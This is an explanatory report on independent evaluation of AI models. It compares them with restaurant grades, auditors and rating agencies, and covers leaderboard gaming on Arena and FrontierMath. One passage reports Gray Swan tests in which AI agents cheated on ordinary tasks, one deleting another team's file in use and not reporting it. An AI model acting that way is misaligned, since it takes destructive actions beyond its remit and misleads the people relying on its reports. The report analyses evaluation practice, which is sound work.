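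Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion in their published reply. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. The Southern California comparison is more convincing because those counties had been through the same outbreak. The lack of a significant difference there removes the best evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. It doesn't prove that the cards did nothing for health, since the better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a large effect. The evidence that customers responded to the grades is much stronger.

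Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, so reputation did not make them unnecessary.

How and where customers see a grade also affects how much they respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp began showing hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with restaurants that scored higher. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, though both displays used the same inspections. Similarly, an AI evaluation result probably has less effect deep in a long report than beside the model's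 price.

### How sellers adapt

When sellers can choose whether to publish a grade, buyers may not know what a missing grade means. In cities where display was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie attribute this to news coverage that had emphasised mandatory display, so customers did not realise that some restaurants could choose not to display their grades. Restaurants with poor grades could take advantage of that. The unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted cannot happen if buyers don't know that a seller has chosen to withhold its grade.

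*Incomplete Disclosure* examined a voluntary grading system for restaurants and found that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grade, while weaker As and stronger Bs did. Its preferred explanation is that the best restaurants withheld their grade to show that they didn't need it. Diners who assumed that every restaurant without a displayed grade was bad would have avoided some of the best ones. Buyers could make the same mistake about a well-known AI developer that ignores a minor certificate.

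Inspectors can also make grades less informative. Daniel Ho found that restaurant grades in San Diego drifted upwards and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. Customers learn very little from an A if nearly every restaurant gets one.

Hospital report cards, which publish results such as patients' death rates, led to a more harmful kind of gaming. Erlei and colleagues' review of the literature notes that the cards influenced both hospitals' behaviour and patients' choices but also led to risk selection, in which a hospital or doctor avoids patients who are likely to do badly. Suppose 2% of a surgeon's ordinary patients die, and 20% of the very sick ones do. If 10% of the surgeon's patients are very sick, the published death rate is 3.8%. The surgeon can lower it to 2% by turning the very sick patients away, without operating any better. Report cards can adjust for how sick the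 patients are, but only as far as the records show it.

An AI developer can raise a model's score on a test that counts only errors by making the model refuse difficult questions. A model that refuses every difficult medical question, for example, will make few medical errors. Buyers therefore need to see how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it is wrong.

Evidence from restaurants is also a limited guide to AI. Erlei and colleagues point out that most research on disclosure concerns experience goods that are fairly simple to regulate. Diners choose restaurants repeatedly, can switch freely, and need to understand only a single letter grade. A hospital may choose a model once, connect it to its records system and stay with it for years.

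### What independent tests reveal about AI models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, publishes how often models answer wrongly and how often they decline to answer. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model say it doesn't know. When a model doesn't answer correctly, it has either guessed or declined, and the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it guessed. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

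A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong, so the table converts the rates into results per hundred questions. The overall score is roughly the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out the other figures for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
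| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same overall score, although Claude gives about eight times as many wrong answers. A research team that checks every answer might prefer Claude because it also gives more right answers. A hospital worried about invented doses might prefer Argon, or at least want to know the difference before buying. The hallucination rate can also mislead when read alone. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve such a rate even if it can answer few questions, as long as it declines nearly all the others.

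The firm's cost figures are just as hard to guess from public information. Gemini 4 Carbon's list price is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. But an average task in the firm's general ranking, the Intelligence Index, cost $7.76 with Carbon and $6.25 with Astra, because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. A buyer who compared only list prices would have picked the model that cost more per task. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found an even larger gap between two models with the same score, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matching GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task.

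The hospital could pay for such tests itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, running that model through an earlier version of the index cost $3,013.30. Getting good questions is harder than paying for the run. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of the current index on tests with private questions or unpublished answers, so that developers cannot train their models on them. That makes the results more trustworthy but prevents buyers from repeating the whole test.

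A high rank on the index is still a poor guide to whether a model meets the hospital's needs. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, in which coding counts for 25% and avoiding guesses only 5%. The hospital would learn more from the individual test results, and even more from testing the two or three best candidates on its own letters.

Some faults are hard to notice even in daily use. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using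 and finished without reporting it, so the customer would have seen only that there was more space.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), titled in translation *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors*, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

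The gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to base a decision on, but the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is probably too small. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so buyers can't tell how often a model cheats from the company that made it. Because the scenarios are invented and Gray Swan keeps its test items private, buyers have to trust that the tests resemble real work.

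Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. If buyers act on these results, they will move towards two of the largest developers. Independent testing would then strengthen leading companies because their models did better, rather than because smaller companies could not afford to take part.

### Whether scores move sales and prices

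AI models with higher prices do not always score higher. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, though both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at the time. OpenAI may have been charging for strengths that the index hardly measures. GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a separate index of coding agents, at less than half the cost per task. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and cost 20% less per token.

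These examples cannot show whether buyers respond to scores. A developer's price also depends on its computing costs and on what its competitors charge. In Los Angeles, inspections took place before anyone published the results, so Jin and Leslie could isolate the effect of publication. With AI, the first independent scores tend to appear within days of a new model's release. If sales then rise, the cause could be the score, the model itself or the advertising.

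List prices alone do not show whether buyers respond to evaluation results. A better test would follow a model that had been on sale for months before an evaluator published something new about it. Gray Swan's launch comes close to this, since it released results for many models at once that were already on the market. If Gemini 3.8 Flash lost business customers in the following weeks and similar models that cheated less did not, that would be good evidence that buyers respond.

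Large buyers can also make evaluation a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to require audits of frontier AI in public procurement, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. This would give developers a reason to undergo audits even if few users understood the results, which is the obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' model. A health ministry that bought only audited models would be acting on the audit certificate for every hospital it supplies, so a badly chosen requirement would affect all of them.

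### What a business certificate covers

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. These controls include who can open customer files and whether former employees lose access. SOC 2 examinations were not designed to test the accuracy of an AI model's answers, for example whether it invents drug doses.

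AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC now offers it together with SOC 2 in a joint scheme with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the scheme combines established assurance practices with quarterly technical testing of agents. SOC 2 covers how the supplier runs its systems, and AIUC-1 covers how its agent performs under test. Desai has a commercial interest as head of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but is frank about the limits of such work.

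Desai warns that an evaluator may agree to examine only a few things, find them satisfactory and issue a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Suppose the hospital needs an agent to be sound in five respects: accuracy on rare cases, protection of patient data, resistance to attack, honest reporting of its own mistakes, and stable behaviour after updates. If the chance of each is 90% and they are independent, the probability that the agent is sound in all five is 59%. If an evaluation establishes with certainty that the agent protects patient data, but examines nothing else, that probability rises to only 66%. A buyer who takes the result as approval of the whole system might assume it is close to 100%.

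Certificates for agents can also confuse buyers, because the company that sells an agent often builds it on another company's model. If the agent passes a test of how it handles patient records, buyers learn little about how the developer trained the underlying model or how that model would behave in a different product. Likewise, an audit of the developer does not show that the seller has connected the model safely to a hospital's records.

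Desai advises executives to find out who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. The hospital should also ask which version the assessors tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Even quarterly retesting can be too infrequent. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a supplier that switched at once could have been selling an untested combination before the next quarterly test was due.

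## Public leaderboards and the advantage of testing in private

Many buyers first encounter independent evaluation through a public ranking, or leaderboard. One of the best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The largest developers have used the ranking in ways that smaller ones mostly have not, even though outsiders run it and anyone can read it for free.

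### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The names appear only after the vote, which stops voters from favouring a famous brand but not from favouring a long, cheerful answer over a correct one. A hospital can therefore use the ranking to learn which answers people like, but it learns much less about which model gets doses right.

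Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some meet weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength, π, and sets the chance that i beats j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, A should beat B 75% of the time and B should beat C 67% of the time. A should beat C 86% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two.

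Arena converts the strengths to scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 means about 53%. Arena ranks models by score and now gives each a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks it could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

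In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. It soon held second place on the leaderboard, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

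LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the tested version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. No rule specifically forbade this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the site's label included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not point out that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away.

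When LMArena tested the standard version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was still a respectable model, ranking 15th of 101 at its release on an index in *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The votes for the experimental version were genuine and LMArena had counted them correctly, but nobody could download that version.

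### Twenty-seven private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Another 16 models on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The study drew on about 2 million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, the researchers collected a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

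These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The sample was also collected while Meta was preparing Llama 4, which probably exaggerates Meta's lead over developers that were not about to release anything. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, which had asked the organisers why its own model appeared so rarely.

A developer that tested privately could see every variant's score and keep the poor ones secret. Arena first replied that it published only the score of the model the developer released. Willison was disappointed that this reply skipped over the study's point that a developer can look at the scores before deciding which variant to release. Arena's rule therefore does not stop a developer from choosing the variant that scored best.

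In a longer reply, Arena denied giving large developers special treatment. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that larger developers submitted more because they built more. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is a fair answer to the charge that only some developers could test privately, at least for a company that knew to ask, but permission to test 27 models is of little use to a university group that has only one.

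### What the best of 27 is worth

If a developer submits several equally good variants, their scores will still differ, because each score depends partly on which prompts came up and who voted. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average. The excess depends on the number of variants and on the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they typically vary by chance.

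Arena normally waits for at least 1,000 votes. After 1,000 votes, luck typically moves an average model's share of wins by about 1.6 percentage points. Between closely matched models, one point on Arena's scale changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard deviation of the score is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
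|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Suppose a small developer submits one model of the same quality. The large developer's best of 27 will rank higher 27 times in 28, or 96% of the time. The small developer would need a model about 22 points better to have an even chance of ranking higher.

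Users would hardly notice such a difference, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. But near the top of a crowded ranking, it can separate models by several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that reads images. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

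Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from luck even when there is no real difference.

Arena's objection to the study's larger estimates is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Testing more variants should raise the gain, so these figures cannot both describe the same simulation. Arena pointed out that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fairly close to the 14 in the table, which ignores ties.

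The excess also shrinks as new users vote. If the original 1,000 votes still count, an excess of 22 points falls to 5.5 after 3,000 new votes. But developers announce their models before those votes come in, and headlines about a first-place ranking stay online after the score falls.

Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer that tests many of them can find one that voters truly prefer. Arena thinks this benefits everyone, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The hospital benefits only if its doctors want the same things as Arena's voters.

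### Who receives the votes and the prompts

Private tests also give developers data, because developers can see what users ask and which answers win. Singh and colleagues estimated that models with closed weights received 61.4% of Arena's data, including 20.4% for OpenAI's and 19.2% for Google's. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that the study understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%, but the study's figures for the two open groups add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points lower.

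They disagree more about how Arena chooses which models to show. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often because this makes the site more enjoyable for users. Its scoring method corrects for how often each model appears, which may keep the scores fair but doesn't even out how much data developers receive. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to the model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

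Old prompts are useful because users submit some of them again, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They then had GPT-4o judge each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

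| Arena data in the final training stage | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's headline gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model became much better at Arena's kind of question but no better at general knowledge. Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it could not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues considered their estimate conservative because large developers have far more Arena data. But companies with popular chatbots already have huge numbers of conversations from their own users, so Arena's data may help them less than it helped this small model.

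Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, including 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. Some turnover is unavoidable, but the kinds of prompt change over time, and a retired model's score doesn't change with them. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on an early kind of task but only 20% on a later kind. When D was retired before the change, B kept its early wins without the later losses, so it ranked too high.

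### What Arena changed

In September 2025 LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag, described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the model's score carries the tag until it has enough new votes. LMArena had proposed the tag only for developers testing more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but sets no specific vote threshold.

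Other changes address the Llama 4 problem. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a launch score for a model it hasn't yet released elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The same policy let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for public models, so a ranked version could behave differently from the one customers use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a newer version of the policy, does not mention this option. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

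Arena did not adopt the two reforms that would have done most to limit selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score and strictly limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Developers can still test as many variants as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. Its rules require at least 20% of comparisons to involve only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

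Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest.

### Owning the exam questions

Users supply the questions on Arena, but other evaluators write their own, and a developer that pays for the questions may get to see them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI soon reported that its o3 model had solved 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

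Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

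In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps such a promise, and keeping it would not remove the whole advantage. A developer that knows a benchmark's topics and difficulty can still train on similar problems, or use the benchmark to choose between versions of its model.

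The 50 held-back problems were meant as a safeguard, because OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, and this arrangement does not provide one. OpenAI is large enough to pay mathematicians to solve fifty problems. The set is also too small to reveal a modest advantage. A model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between about 13% and 37% on fifty of them, so a drop from 25% to 17% could easily be chance.

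Epoch AI's benchmark pages now disclose OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also warns that OpenAI ran the o3 tests itself and may have used more computing power, a more capable set-up or different problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in an answer key make access to it more valuable, because a model that has seen the key can gain marks on problems where a correct solution would be marked wrong. No other developer could have compared its model's answers with the key and reported a mistake on the problems that only OpenAI could see.

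### Permission to publish

An evaluator's contract can also limit what the public learns. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI lets Epoch test any developer's model on FrontierMath and publish the result. But Epoch cannot share the private questions without OpenAI's written permission, which makes it hard for another evaluator to check its work.

Epoch had better terms when it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and promised to publish the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48. Under Arena's rules, a developer can withdraw an unreleased model, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

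Contracts with ordinary customers can be stricter. Some software companies forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. A ban on bypassing a model's safeguards can have a similar effect, because testing a safeguard means trying to bypass it. Before its trial, the hospital should check whether it may share the results with other hospitals.

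Evaluators can choose where to run a model that has downloadable weights. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. With a closed model, the questions usually have to pass through computers that the developer controls or has approved.

### How far the ranking favours large developers

A developer that privately tests dozens of variants gains perhaps 10 to 25 points from luck, and less once fresh votes arrive. That can decide which of several similar models ranks first, but it cannot lift a poor model above a much better one. Customising a model for the voters can raise its score more, as the fall of the standard Maverick showed. Access to data may also help more than luck, and fresh votes do not remove that advantage because the data has changed the model itself.

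Any company can legally use these methods, but each is easier for one that can afford to train many variants or commission a benchmark. A smaller developer still benefits from a free ranking that shows its model to millions of people who cannot see the brand. The hospital can reduce the large developers' advantage by ignoring preliminary scores and treating models with overlapping rank spreads as tied. It can also include a model from a developer it has never heard of when it picks which ones to try on its own letters.

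## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4. Financial auditors work on similar terms, as do many of the private inspectors who certify food, timber and factories. Under this auditee-pays model, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The arrangement is convenient because the company has the money, wants the certificate and must let the auditor in anyway.

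### What an evaluator stands to lose

The fee for the current job is the easiest pressure on an evaluator to remove. The developer can owe the same fee whatever the report finds, so that the fee gives the evaluator no reason to soften the result. A report that is paid for only if it is favourable is worthless. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* makes the fee independent of the result for systems that the school tests on clinical scenarios. The school's assessors also fix the scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any output, and the applicant may correct factual errors but has no say over ratings.

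Even with a guaranteed fee, an evaluator has a financial reason to please a developer that might rehire it. Suppose a developer rehires its evaluator each year with a probability of 90%, and a harsh report lowers that to 50% for the following year only. The harsh report reduces the number of future jobs the evaluator can expect from nine to five, costing it four fees.

An evaluator that also does consulting for its client has more income to lose. The client can punish it by cancelling the consulting contract, which attracts less attention than dismissing an auditor. An evaluator that advises on safeguards may also later have to judge its own advice.

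An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them. METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on developers for model access and free tokens. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could cause them to lose access to future models. In one respect this dependence is worse than dependence on fees, because an evaluator can find another paying client, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models.

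It would help if developers promised evaluators access that could not be withdrawn after a bad report. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access but no formal access commitments, and that it thought evaluators should have such commitments. Working from desks at Anthropic gives METR far more access than it had then, but still by invitation.

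Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may hold shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there, and may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because a complete ban could leave too few experts.

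### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after publishing false accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron was also paying Andersen millions in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

Enron's auditor, Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and could have survived without Enron's fees, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose. The case therefore does not quite fit the warning Brundage and colleagues draw from it, which is about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and such a limit would probably have missed the problem at Andersen. If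 a large consultancy moves into AI evaluation, its partners could likewise depend on a client that the firm could do without.

After Enron, Congress created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not require it. American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

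Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the issuers of bonds and other debt usually paid for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than the ratings investors saw, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

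In a second study, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Letting the client choose the evaluator can mislead buyers even when every evaluator is honest. In the AI market described earlier, half the models are good, and an audit passes 90% of good models and 20% of poor ones. Suppose a developer can hire several such auditors in turn and publish only a pass, and that the auditors' mistakes are independent. The table leaves out the auditors' fees.

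| Auditors a developer can try | Poor models that get a pass | What buyers should offer for a passed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 87 |
| 3 | 49% | 77 |
| 5 | 67% | 72 |
| 7 | 79% | 69 |

Once developers can try seven auditors, they withdraw their good models, because the price no longer covers the 70 it costs to supply one. This happens even though no auditor has lied or lowered its standards. Real auditors would tend to make some of the same mistakes, which slows the decline.

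In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to require payment upfront, so an agency could earn something even if the issuer took its business elsewhere. Upfront payment makes shopping around more expensive but doesn't reveal the ratings that an issuer chose not to use. For AI, a public register that listed every evaluation when a developer commissioned it would let buyers ask about any whose results weren't published.

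### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

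The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

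In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors throughout.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know that anyone might check their readings.

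| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the ordinary system, auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but re-checks found only 19% there. Such a reading lets the client pass without looking implausibly low.

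Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. The same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. This also counts against the idea, which Duflo and colleagues trace to Max Bazerman and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

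When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at plants in the comparison group. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

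The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. In more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The best separate evidence is for the bonuses for accuracy, because reported pollution jumped at plants with assigned auditors just as those bonuses began.

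The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the plant. The results cover only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### What AI could copy

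Random assignment and flat fees from a central pool need no new technology, but they only work if evaluators can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of groups can assess whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's internal tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as it is with AI developers.

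Re-checking results is cheap for some AI tests and nearly impossible for others. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same saved version of a model, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. If the first evaluator reported a score of 80% on 1,000 questions and the second gets 65%, the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the developer has to keep that exact version available, with the same filters and settings. Otherwise, it can blame any difference on an update.

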